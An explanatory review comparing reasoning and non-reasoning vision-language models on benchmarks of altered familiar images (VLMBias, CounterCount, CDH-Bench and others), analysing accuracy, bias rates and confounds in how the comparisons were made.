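# Are reasoning models less prone to visual bias than comparable models without reasoning?

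## What visual bias is and how reasoning could affect it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When a familiar thing looks different from usual, these models often report the usual version. For example, when shown a realistic image of a puma with five legs and asked "How many legs does this animal have?", the model answers "four". The image comes from VLMBias, a test set of altered pictures of well-known subjects presented in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025).

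"Visual bias" here means the tendency to give the usual answer even when the image contradicts it. It does not refer to social prejudice. It is narrower than hallucination, which is any statement about an image that the image does not support, whatever the cause. A model that answers "seven" about the puma hallucinates, but it does not show visual bias.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Whether they make the puma mistake less often than comparable models that answer immediately depends on how they use the picture while reasoning and on what "comparable" means.

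### From picture to answer

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, to a language model, which produces the text. A small connecting module usually sits between them, as in the Qwen3-VL models that Alibaba's Qwen (2025) team describes in its technical report. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the steps for another family. The software cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each square, then merges each block of three by three squares into one unit, called a token. The language model receives at most 70 to 1,120 of these image tokens, depending on the setting. (One member of the family, the 12B model, has no separate encoder and maps larger squares into the language model almost directly.)

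The language model then writes its answer one text token (a word or part of one) at a time, computing each from the image tokens, the question and the text it has already written. To count the puma's legs, it can draw on the image and on what it learned in training, which is stored in its internal settings, or weights. Pumas in the training material have four legs, so the model expects four. This kind of expectation is called a learned prior. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) traces such priors both to large collections of text and to the visual patterns in models' training data.

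Priors are mostly useful. If tall grass hides two of a puma's legs, "four" is still the best answer to how many legs it has. They become a problem when the picture plainly shows something else.

A reasoning model is trained to write a chain of intermediate text before its final answer. The number of tokens in this text, called reasoning tokens, measures how long the model reasoned. A thinking mode is a setting that turns reasoning on or off within the same model. In Gemma 4, a short marker in the instructions at the start of the conversation turns it on; without the marker, the model goes straight to its answer. The image tokens stay in the input throughout (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026, *Seeing Is Not Checking*), so even a late step in the chain can draw on the picture.

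### Measuring the pull of the prior

A photograph of an ordinary puma cannot reveal visual bias, because a model that counts the legs and a model that recalls the usual number will both answer "four". *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about camels' humps, noting that high accuracy may look just like real use of the image when the prior and the picture agree. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing altered so that the learned prior gives the wrong answer. The canonical answer is the one that is right for the ordinary object but wrong for the altered one, such as "four" for a five-legged puma. The unaltered picture serves as a control, since a model that cannot count a normal puma's legs has a problem other than bias.

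*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) has a compact notation for this. For an image *I* and a question *q*, let *E* be the answer that the image supports and *P* the answer that the prior favours, with *E* ≠ *P*. The model should return *E*. If it returns *P*, the error counts as prior-driven. That leaves answers which are neither, such as "three" or "six" for the puma, or a reply too vague to score. Every scored answer falls into one of these groups, so their shares add up to one:

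accuracy + bias rate + other = 1

Counterfactual accuracy is the share of answers on counterfactual images that match what the image shows. The bias rate is the share of all answers on those images that give the canonical answer.

Reporting only one of the two is not enough, because the other cannot be worked out from it. As an invented example, suppose a model answers questions about 100 pictures of five-legged animals, first immediately and then after reasoning, and that the reasoning could have three different outcomes.

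| | "Five" (correct) | "Four" (canonical) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Reasoning, outcome A | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Reasoning, outcome B | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Reasoning, outcome C | 45 | 45 | 10 |

In outcome A, the bias rate falls by 25 points, but the model is no more accurate because it replaces "four" with other wrong counts. Sun and colleagues track "other" answers because a change may reduce prior-following errors by making a model less certain, without making it better at using the image. In outcome B, accuracy improves but the prior is as strong as before. A defence against visual bias should move answers from the canonical count to the true one, which happens only in outcome C.

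The share of *wrong* answers that are canonical is easy to confuse with the bias rate. In outcome B, this share rises from 70 out of 80 to 70 out of 70, while the bias rate stays the same.

The form of the question matters as well. Asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", a model can give only the correct answer or the canonical one, apart from replies that can't be scored, so any rise in accuracy means an equal fall in bias rate. Outcome A could not occur. Alzahrani and colleagues leave out yes/no questions for another reason, which is that vision-language models tend to answer "yes". Their multiple-choice version has four options: the true count, the canonical count and two decoys. A model that guessed at random would score 25 per cent on both accuracy and bias rate. Compared with the top row of the table, that would look like a large fall in bias and a small gain in accuracy.

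A model may also make errors simply because it counts badly. Alzahrani and colleagues keep most of their counts small, since errors on small numbers are less likely to come from the difficulty of counting. In this respect, counting five legs is a better test of bias than counting nineteen lines on a game board.

### Two opposed expectations

Vo and colleagues divide exact counting into finding the relevant objects and keeping track of the total. Written reasoning lets a model record a partial count, which it can't do if it answers at once. When counting legs, for example, the model can note each one it finds and build on those notes. It can also correct itself. Lyu and colleagues list inspecting intermediate steps and revising early mistakes among the reasons to expect written reasoning to make answers more reliable.

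Alzahrani and colleagues make the case using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic judgement ("System 1") and slow, deliberate thought ("System 2"). In this analogy, "four" is a System 1 answer triggered by shallow recognition of the animal, and thinking mode is the closest thing a model has to System 2. The analogy assumes that a model makes more use of the image when it generates the extra text, which is the question at issue.

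A model's written reasoning need not reflect what is in the image. A model could write "I can see two legs in front and two behind" from general knowledge of pumas, without counting the legs in the picture. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Thinking with Visual Grounding* that reasoning in words often doesn't specify which regions of the image support it, which makes it hard to verify. They train models to mark the objects they mention with a point or a box as they reason. A model that properly checked the five-legged puma part by part would then put a point on each leg, and a reader could see whether one was missing.

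Reasoning could also make visual bias worse. The language model that carries the prior also writes the reasoning chain, and it may naturally begin with "This is a puma, and pumas have four legs." That sentence becomes part of the input for every later step, so the later steps can be influenced by the written claim as well as by the prior itself. Lyu and colleagues note that a false visual claim can enter the chain early, through a perception error or a misleading context, and that the model has to use the image to correct it, even though the image is still available. Long reasoning may add to the problem by reducing the image's share of the input. A 280-token image makes up most of the input when the question is short, but less than a tenth of it after 3,000 tokens of reasoning. These figures alone don't show whether the smaller share does any harm.

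Both expectations assume that the vision encoder captures the fifth leg. If the image tokens contain no information about it, reasoning cannot recover it. A long reasoning chain might still lead the model to change its first answer from "four" to a range of wrong numbers, as in outcome A. Successful checking should produce outcome C. If the chain mostly repeats the prior, the bias rate should stay the same or rise.

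### What counts as a comparable model

"Comparable models" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much changes along with the reasoning.

The loosest comparison is between different models released at about the same time, such as OpenAI's 2025 models o3, which reasons, and GPT-4.1, which does not. The models may also differ in vision encoder, size, training data and how they handle image resolution. If only one of them got the puma right, reasoning would be one of several possible explanations.

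Models from the same family allow a closer comparison. Qwen released Qwen3-VL in thinking and non-thinking variants that share a basic design but differ in their later training. The non-thinking models learned from examples in the standard format, while the thinking models learned from worked chains of reasoning, in a collection weighted towards hard problems in science and mathematics. Qwen filtered the picture-based mathematics problems in that collection, removing any that another of its models could solve without the picture. This confounds the comparison, because a model trained on the remaining problems might rely on images more for that reason alone. The two variants also have separate weights, and *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that the thinking variant has no way to switch its reasoning off, so a researcher who wants direct answers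 has to use the non-thinking variant.

Gemma 4 allows a tighter comparison because the same model, with identical weights, can run with thinking on or off. The other settings can still differ between the two modes. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, the openly available models without thinking used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and could generate at most 128 tokens. With thinking on, the same models chose tokens partly at random, following their default settings, and could generate up to 16,384. Random sampling can change an answer by itself. If "five" has a 30 per cent chance and "four" has 60 per cent, greedy decoding always gives "four", whereas sampling in proportion to those chances gives "five" in about three runs out of ten.

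Training a model to reason may change how it handles pictures even when its thinking is switched off. Both modes share that training, so comparing them isolates the effect of *using* reasoning on a given question from the effect of having *learned* to reason. Comparisons between sister models or unrelated models mix the two effects.

The tightest comparison uses one model with thinking on, and the experimenter varies the amount of reasoning, for example by setting low, medium and high limits on reasoning tokens for the same picture of a puma. Little else changes, though a strict limit may cut the reasoning off halfway, and a poor answer could then reflect the interruption rather than the shorter reasoning. If researchers instead let the model reason freely and sort the answers by length afterwards, the results can mislead, because a confusing picture may lead to both long reasoning and a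 wrong answer. Longer reasoning would then look harmful even though the difficulty of the picture caused the error.

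## Different models compared on altered pictures of familiar things

Vo and colleagues showed the altered pictures in VLMBias, including the five-legged puma, to five models from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning first. The reasoning models did slightly better on average, but their whole lead came from one of the seven tasks, counting chess pieces.

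### How VLMBias works

Each task takes something with a well-known count or appearance and changes it slightly.

| Task | Alteration | Usual answer → correct answer | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | One leg added to 23 birds and 68 mammals | 4 legs → 5 (mammals) | 273 |
| Logos | Extra elements in two shoe logos and three car logos | 3 Adidas stripes → 4 | 207 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | Standard count → one more or one fewer | 120 |
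| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced in the starting position | 32 pieces → 31 | 144 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | Standard count → one more or one fewer | 84 |
| Optical illusions | Two shapes that only look different made truly different | "Equal" → "not equal" | 396 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours | Count that fits the pattern → actual count | 168 |

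The 1,392 images are 464 distinct pictures, each at three sizes from 384 to 1,152 pixels along the longer side. Half of the 132 illusion pictures are unaltered originals, so 398 of the 464 pictures contradict the expected answer.

Image generators produced the pictures of animals and logos, and code produced the rest. For the animals, o4-mini proposed a list of species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg, and people discarded the pictures in which the extra leg was unclear. The generators are also biased toward familiar versions of things. When asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every animal question wrong, so it gained no visible advantage from the use of Google's generator.

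The questions are deliberately neutral, because a hint at the usual answer could cause a mistake regardless of the picture. For example, they refer to Nike's swooshes as "stylized curves" so that the brand name doesn't prompt the usual number. Each counting task has two wordings, one using "how many" and one using "count".

As a control, Vo and colleagues asked two questions about each of 66 unaltered images, covering every task except the grids, which the researchers had invented. All five models scored 100 per cent, so they could all give the canonical answers. For the illusions, the models only had to name the illusion and give its usual question and answer.

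People find the altered animals easy. Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animal task alone, showing each person five ordinary and five altered pictures for a fixed time, with no time limit for choosing an answer. When people saw the altered pictures for a fifth of a second, their accuracy was 50 per cent and their bias rate was 34 per cent. With two seconds of viewing, accuracy was 93.75 per cent and the bias rate was 5 per cent. The five models averaged 2.12 per cent accuracy on the same task. The comparison isn't exact, because the people chose from a list and the models had to produce a number, but the human results show that the extra legs are clearly visible.

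### The main results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows average the seven tasks with equal weight, so the 84 game-board images count for as much as the 396 illusion images.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) | o4-mini (reasoning) | Sonnet 3.7 (no reasoning) | GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 9.52 |
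| Logos | 1.96 | 7.60 | 9.31 | 2.72 | 9.07 |
| Flags | 10.42 | 5.00 | 14.58 | 13.75 | 2.50 |
| Chess pieces | 26.74 | 42.71 | 44.10 | 9.03 | 8.68 |
| Game boards | 2.38 | 2.38 | 4.76 | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| Optical illusions | 49.81 | 50.38 | 51.26 | 54.29 | 48.61 |
| Patterned grids | 20.83 | 20.54 | 17.56 | 34.52 | 18.75 |
| **Average accuracy** | 16.02 | 18.50 | 20.25 | 16.59 | 13.88 |
| **Average bias rate** | 76.79 | 74.81 | 73.66 | 76.63 | 76.62 |

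Vo and colleagues don't give averages for the two groups, but we can calculate them from their figures. The three reasoning models average 18.3 per cent accuracy, against 15.2 per cent for the two that answered without reasoning. Their average bias rates are 75.1 and 76.6 per cent respectively. These small differences fit the study's description of the reasoning models as only marginally better.

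VLMBias also includes yes/no questions about whether the picture shows the usual thing. On unaltered pictures, every model correctly answered "yes" every time. On altered pictures, the correct answer was "no", and reasoning models gave it 25.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 24.6 per cent for the others.

### The chess-piece task

Taking out the chess-piece task reverses the order of the two groups. These averages also come from the study's task-by-task figures:

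| | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Bias rate, reasoning | Bias rate, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks | 18.3 | 15.2 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Chess pieces only | 37.9 | 8.9 | 58.2 | 82.5 |
| The other six tasks | 15.0 | 16.3 | 77.9 | 75.7 |

On chess pieces, the difference between the reasoning models and the others is large. When the reasoning models avoid the standard count, they give the correct count rather than another wrong one.

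The task uses the starting positions of Western chess and xiangqi, or Chinese chess, both of which have 32 pieces. In half the pictures, Vo and colleagues removed one piece and asked how many pieces there were. In the other half, they replaced a piece with another of the same colour, such as a knight with a bishop, and asked how many bishops there were. All three reasoning models beat both models without reasoning on both games. On Western chess, o3 and o4-mini got more than 55 per cent right and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 17 per cent, but Gemini did best on xiangqi, with 36 per cent.

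The reason chess is different is a matter of conjecture, but it may be that a chess position is easy to write down. A model can list the pieces square by square in its written reasoning, and a missing knight then leaves a gap in the list. A total of 31 pieces is also hard to reach without adding up smaller counts, whereas a model can count five legs without notes.

Vo and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models spot anomalies in well-structured abstract images. That can't be the full explanation, because the game boards and patterned grids are also well-structured abstract images, and the reasoning models were only about 2 points ahead on the boards and were 7 points behind on the grids. The idea that reasoning helps models list what is in a picture fits the board results better, because chess pieces have names and places, while the lines on a Go board all look alike. But the reasoning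 models may also have seen more chess in training, and the study has no test to distinguish these explanations.

### Animal legs, illusions and grids

The animal task is a purer test of visual bias than chess because its counts are small. Each model gave 546 answers, two for each image. The published percentages correspond to 52 correct answers for GPT-4.1, five for o3, one for o4-mini and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4.1, which didn't reason, was the only model to get more than five right. But it still gave the usual number about 80 per cent of the time, and slightly less than half of its other answers were right.

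The illusion scores are much higher, at around 50 per cent, but they are misleading because half the pictures are originals, so a model can score 50 per cent by always giving the textbook answer without using the picture. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, so the textbook answer to "Are the two red circles equal in size?" is "yes". In the altered version, the circles are unequal and the correct answer is "no".

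Most of the models did something close to this. A model that detected the changes would give the textbook answer to nearly all the originals and almost none of the altered versions, but o3 gave it to 92 per cent of the originals and 91 per cent of the altered pictures. The figures were 90 and 88 per cent for o4-mini, 92 and 95 per cent for GPT-4.1, and about 73 per cent in both cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 3.7 gave the textbook answer to only 43 per cent of the originals and 34 per cent of the altered pictures. It got 66 per cent of the altered illusions right, by far the best score, but mainly because it tended to reject the textbook answer whether or not the picture had changed.

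The bias rate for this task has a related problem. For four of the five models, the published accuracy and bias rate add up to exactly 100 per cent across the altered and unaltered illusions, so the "bias rate" includes wrong answers about the unaltered ones, even though those answers go *against* the textbook. If the averages use only the altered illusions, the bias rate is about 80 per cent for the reasoning models and about 79 for the others, so the small advantage of reasoning disappears even with chess included. The accuracy lead shrinks from 3 points to less than half a point. Much of this change occurs because Sonnet often rejects the textbook answer, so the new figures are not evidence against reasoning, but they do show that a small change in the calculation can remove the lead.

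Vo and colleagues drew the patterned grids from scratch, so no model could have learned in training how many dots a given cell should contain. Instead, the neighbouring cells suggest the wrong number, so the task tests whether models follow a pattern within the picture rather than a learned prior about the world. This was also Sonnet 3.7's best task, at 34.5 per cent. Without the grids and the chess pieces, the two groups are level, at 14.1 per cent for the reasoning models and 14.2 for the others. The reversed order on the six tasks is therefore no better evidence that reasoning does harm than the original lead was that it helps.

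### Chance and other differences between the models

The scores of individual models are stable. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times each, the models averaged 19.5 and 16.2 per cent accuracy, respectively, each with a spread of less than one point across runs, so the difference between them on this test is real. But any claim about reasoning models in general rests on only five models.

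That lead is weak evidence. If reasoning made no difference, each of the ten ways to pick three models out of five would be equally likely to be the reasoning group. The actual group has the second-highest average accuracy of the ten, behind the one that replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sonnet 3.7, so chance alone would produce a lead at least this large in two cases out of ten. Even if all three reasoning models had come out on top, chance would produce that result in one case out of ten, so five models could not have settled the question. Without the chess task, the actual group ranks ninth.

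The five models also come from three companies, so comparing models from the same company removes some of the other differences between them. Across all seven tasks, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat its GPT-4.1 by 4.6 and 6.4 points. Without chess, o3 scores 14.5 per cent, GPT-4.1 14.7 and o4-mini 16.3.

Vo and colleagues also tested a small and a large version of two openly available model families that don't reason. The larger version was more biased in both families. The bias rate rose from 52.6 to 67.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 59.0 to 72.3 per cent in Pixtral, from the French company Mistral. These differences of 13 to 15 points are roughly ten times the 1.5-point gap between the reasoning models and the others. The researchers suggest that larger models have memorised more of the associations that mislead them. If so, a small reasoning model could look less biased than a large model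 without reasoning because it is smaller.

Training has a large effect too. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, scored 33.3 per cent, well above all five models in the main comparison.

How a model handles image size may also affect the results. Going from the smallest to the largest version of each picture raised accuracy by 5.9 points for o4-mini, 4.3 for o3 and 3.2 for Sonnet 3.7, but by less than one point for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning group's lead grew from 2.3 points on the smallest pictures to 3.7 on the largest. The larger pictures may simply suit o3 and o4-mini, or reasoning may help only when there is enough detail to use.

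The test's design may have worked against the reasoning models. In early trials, some models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a plain white background. Vo and colleagues then made the task harder by putting the logos on shoes and cars. This is a reasonable way to find where models fail, but it removed an easier version that o4-mini could pass.

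Finally, comparing the three "reasoning models" with the other two only partly compares answers given with and without reasoning. Vo and colleagues tested Sonnet 3.7, which can reason, with its extended thinking mode off, and o3 used no reasoning tokens on about 36 per cent of the questions.

### GPT-5, Grok-4 and the wider set of models

Vo and colleagues later added two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4. GPT-5 did much better than the earlier models, with 30.7 per cent accuracy and a bias rate of 57.4 per cent. Grok-4 reached only 17.7 per cent accuracy, although its bias rate was even lower than GPT-5's, at 54.3 per cent.

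Grok-4's bias rate was 19 points lower than o4-mini's, but its accuracy was also 2.5 points lower. It gave the usual answer less often, but mostly gave other wrong answers instead. About 28 per cent of its answers were neither correct nor the usual answer, against 6 per cent for o4-mini. GPT-5 also had a lower bias rate, but most of that fall was matched by a rise in accuracy.

Chess again accounts for much of GPT-5's success. GPT-5 got 84.7 per cent of the chess-piece questions right, almost twice o4-mini's score, and this task provides more than half of its 10.5-point lead over o4-mini in the overall average. It also improved on flags, to 25.8 per cent, and on logos, to 15.0 per cent. On animal legs it scored 4.8 per cent, more than any earlier reasoning model but only half what GPT-4.1 scored without reasoning.

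GPT-5's published score on the game boards may be a copying error. The study lists 18.15 per cent for both the boards and the patterned grids. On the grids, that is 61 correct answers out of 336, but no whole number of correct answers out of the boards' 168 gives that percentage. If the board score is wrong, GPT-5's average is wrong too.

The study covers eleven general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and the four open models. Five of the eleven reason before answering and six do not. The group averages below again come from the published figures, and the reasoning group's average includes the doubtful GPT-5 score.

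| | Five reasoning models | Six models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven tasks | 20.6 | 14.5 |
| Accuracy without chess pieces | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| Bias rate, all seven tasks | 67.4 | 67.5 |

The larger set makes the pattern clearer. The reasoning models' lead in accuracy doubles to about 6 points, but it disappears without chess. The bias rates are practically the same. The models still differ in other ways, and the larger set may add to those differences, because all four open models are in the group without reasoning and the newest models are in the reasoning group.

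### Other tests from 2026

Two larger tests from 2026 also compare several models on pictures that contradict expectations, but neither was designed to compare reasoning models with others.

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContraSense, a set of 4,698 items built around scenes such as a burning ice cube or a cat larger than a house. A language model wrote each description and its questions, an image generator drew the scene, and five people checked the results and removed faulty items. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions on topics such as colour, number and what is odd about the scene. The main score for a picture is the model's lowest on any of the six questions, so one wrong answer can make it low.

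On the odd scenes, GPT-4.1 scored highest of the eight models, with 60.0 per cent, while people scored 96.0 per cent. On similar questions about ordinary pictures, GPT-4.1 scored 86.1 per cent, which is 26 points higher. The gap for the other models was between 33 and 45 points. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the descriptions and questions for the test.

ContraSense also shows that models may barely need the picture to answer questions about ordinary scenes. When Lin and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the models still averaged more than 95 per cent on the common-sense questions written for those scenes. They did far worse on the matching questions about odd scenes, where general knowledge no longer gives the answer.

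None of the eight models in ContraSense is a reasoning model, so the gap between 60 and 96 per cent can't show whether reasoning would help. The test also has no bias rate, because it doesn't separate canonical answers from other wrong options. A low score can reflect poor vision as well as a strong prior.

The other test is PriVE-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, which does record canonical answers. It contains 1,469 altered images in five areas: missing parts of objects, counting, fashion logos, everyday products and brain scans. The researchers switched reasoning off for all eight models, or set it to the minimum where a model did not allow that, so that they could compare the use of visual evidence without different amounts of deliberation. They also stated the usual expectation in the prompt before the question, which makes the test harder than VLMBias in that respect.

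GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on the altered images, with 46.7 and 46.6 per cent accuracy and bias rates of about 51 per cent. On counting alone, GPT-5 got 15.1 per cent right and gave the canonical answer 84.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did better on VLMBias, where it did reason, but the two tests use different pictures, questions and prompts, so comparing the results can't show whether reasoning helped.

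PriVE-Bench has a problem similar to the one with Sonnet 3.7 and the illusions. Google's Gemma-3-12B had the highest accuracy on the altered counting pictures, 36.8 per cent, but the lowest on the unaltered ones, 54.0 per cent. Its low bias rate on the altered pictures may therefore result partly from poor counting, as well as from better use of the image.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* tests reasoning models but doesn't compare them with models that answer without reasoning. On CDH-Bench, another set of pictures that defy common sense, the researchers had each of three models write eight separate chains of reasoning per question. The chance that at least one of the eight answers was right was 15 to 22 points higher than the chance that a single answer was right. The chance that every sampled answer followed the prior fell by 14 to 18 points. The researchers conclude that the models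 had perceived the correct detail but the prior usually suppressed it. Some of the rise could come from guessing, since eight guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one.

VLMBias shows a smaller effect of the same kind. In an average run, o4-mini answered 19.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and over five runs it answered 30.2 per cent correctly at least once. For Sonnet 3.7, used without reasoning, the figures were 16.2 and 22.9 per cent. Repetition thus helped the reasoning model somewhat more, but someone who asks only once gets a single answer and can't tell whether it is correct.

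The two larger tests show how much models differ when reasoning plays little or no part. Accuracy on altered pictures ranged from 27.5 to 46.7 per cent among the eight models in PriVE-Bench and from 35.9 to 60.0 per cent among the eight in ContraSense. These spreads of 19 and 24 points arose from other differences between the models, such as size and training, so a 3-point lead for three reasoning models over two others on VLMBias is too small to attribute to reasoning.

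## The same model or family with and without reasoning

In the closest published test of whether reasoning reduces visual bias, Alzahrani and colleagues turned thinking on and off in four models and tested them on CounterCount, their collection of altered pictures. Thinking raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only about 4 points. Another test, CDH-Bench, compares models from the same family with and without reasoning training. The models with reasoning training scored 8 to 16 points higher on multiple-choice questions, but some or all of that gain may come from the training rather than from thinking before answering.

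### The CounterCount pictures

CounterCount contains 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one that shows the same subject with an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels or a gecko with one leg. Google's image generator Nano-Banana generated each ordinary picture and then edited it to make the second, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from birds and food to flags and currency symbols.

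Most of the counts are small, and people found the counting easy. Twenty-five people answered a multiple-choice question about each picture, with at most 25 seconds per screen. The majority answer was right for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. A single unprepared person would probably score somewhat lower, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes and everyone had first passed a qualifying test that included altered pictures.

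Alzahrani and colleagues then tested 16 models with reasoning off. Fourteen were openly available, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. The models gave the canonical count for 39.1 per cent of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4 per cent, so 77 per cent of their errors were canonical. If the errors had been random, about a third would have been canonical, because each question had three wrong options. When the models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 46.8 per cent, and the bias rate was 39.3 per cent.

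Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 64.6 per cent of the altered pictures right.

The bias rate was also higher when the edit removed parts (64 to 67 per cent) than when it added them (22 to 36 per cent). Many of CounterCount's additions are large, such as the giraffe's four extra heads. This may be one reason models do much better on CounterCount than on VLMBias, where each altered animal has just one extra leg.

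### Turning thinking on

Alzahrani and colleagues tested the effect of thinking on a small and a large model from each of two families that allow it to be turned on or off: Qwen3.5 (4B and 27B) and Gemma-4 (E2B and 31B). The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. They used the same prompt in both settings. The table shows the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points. The last row is calculated from the other two.

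| Change with thinking on | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +3.8 | +4.6 |
| Bias rate | −3.2 | −4.1 |
| Other errors | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Most of the rise in accuracy matches a fall in canonical answers, so on average answers moved from the canonical count to the true one, not to other wrong numbers.

But thinking raised the four models' score by only 3.8 points, a net gain of about 84 correct answers out of the 2,216 multiple-choice answers they gave about altered pictures. That is about 9 per cent of the 42.1-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures across all 16 models. A one-sentence warning that pictures might be altered brought a similar gain, averaging 4.3 points across the 16.

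CounterCount shows the results for each of the four models only in charts, without numbers. The average gain could therefore come from similar gains in all four or from a large gain in one or two.

The models also used greedy decoding with thinking off but random sampling with thinking on. Sampling can make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so it may account for part of the 3.8-point gain or have kept the gain from being larger. Using the same random sampling with thinking off would isolate the effect of thinking.

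Each model also had only one run with thinking on. This probably matters less for the average than for the individual models. When Vo and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Alzahrani and colleagues also don't report how much reasoning the models used, only the limit on it.

### How CDH-Bench measures the pull of the prior

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests relations and attributes as well as counting. Its 300 pairs of pictures include 100 with unusual counts, such as a six-fingered hand, 100 with unusual relations, such as mice hunting cats, and 100 with unusual attributes, such as a blue banana. The questions are the same for both pictures in a pair, and a model gets only one picture at a time.

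One question is multiple choice, with four options: the answer for the altered picture, the answer for the ordinary picture and two others. The other is a yes/no question that mentions both possibilities, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?"

Besides accuracy, the researchers use three measures:

drop = ordinary accuracy − counterfactual accuracy

relative prior dependency = drop ÷ ordinary accuracy

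commonsense collapse rate = canonical errors ÷ all errors on counterfactual images

The multiple-choice results for Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, which answers without reasoning, illustrate these measures. The published percentages correspond to 278 correct answers on the 300 ordinary pictures (92.7 per cent) and 138 on the altered ones (46.0 per cent). Dividing the 46.7-point drop by 92.7 gives a relative prior dependency of 50.4 per cent, so the model loses about half of its ordinary accuracy when the picture contradicts the prior. Of its 162 errors on the altered pictures, 137 were canonical, which gives a collapse rate of 84.6 per cent.

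None of the three is the bias rate, but the collapse rate and the accuracy together determine it:

bias rate = (1 − counterfactual accuracy) × commonsense collapse rate

In the example, this is 54.0 per cent of 84.6 per cent, which is 45.7 per cent, or 137 out of 300.

The drop can mislead because it also shrinks when a model does badly on ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues warn of this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest drop of eight leading models on the yes/no questions but also the lowest accuracy on the ordinary pictures. The collapse rate can also mislead, because it rises when a model makes fewer errors of other kinds.

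### Qwen3-VL Instruct and Thinking

Chen and colleagues compared the Instruct and Thinking variants of Qwen3-VL at four sizes. The table shows the models' multiple-choice results on the altered pictures as percentages. The accuracy figures come from the study, and the bias rates and other errors follow from the formula above.

| Size | Accuracy, Instruct | Accuracy, Thinking | Bias rate, Instruct | Bias rate, Thinking | Other errors, Instruct | Other errors, Thinking |
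|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 32.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| 4B | 34.3 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 8B | 42.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| 32B | 46.0 | 60.5 | 45.7 | 32.8 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

The Thinking variant is 8 to 16 points more accurate at every size. Even the smallest Thinking model is more accurate than the largest Instruct model, which has about 16 times as many weights. The Thinking variant's bias rate is also 10 to 13 points lower at 2B, 4B and 32B.

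The 8B models are the exception. The Thinking variant gave 134 canonical answers and the Instruct variant 137, so the prior was about as strong in both. The Thinking variant was more accurate almost entirely because it made fewer errors of other kinds. Its higher collapse rate, 89.3 per cent compared with 78.7 for Instruct, is therefore misleading, because it suggests a stronger pull towards the canonical answer even though the Thinking variant gave slightly fewer canonical answers.

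At 2B, much of the improvement has little to do with visual bias, because the Thinking variant was better at answering these questions whether or not the picture contradicted the prior. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the ordinary pictures, from 74 to 93 per cent, and by 16 points on the altered ones. At the three larger sizes, accuracy on the ordinary pictures rose by 6 points or less, so a general improvement in answering explains less of the improvement on the altered ones.

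The yes/no results favour the Thinking variant less. Its lead on altered pictures was 17.7, 3.0, 8.0 and 0.7 points, from the smallest size to the largest. At 32B, the lead was more than 14 points on multiple-choice questions about the same pictures, but only 0.7 points on yes/no questions.

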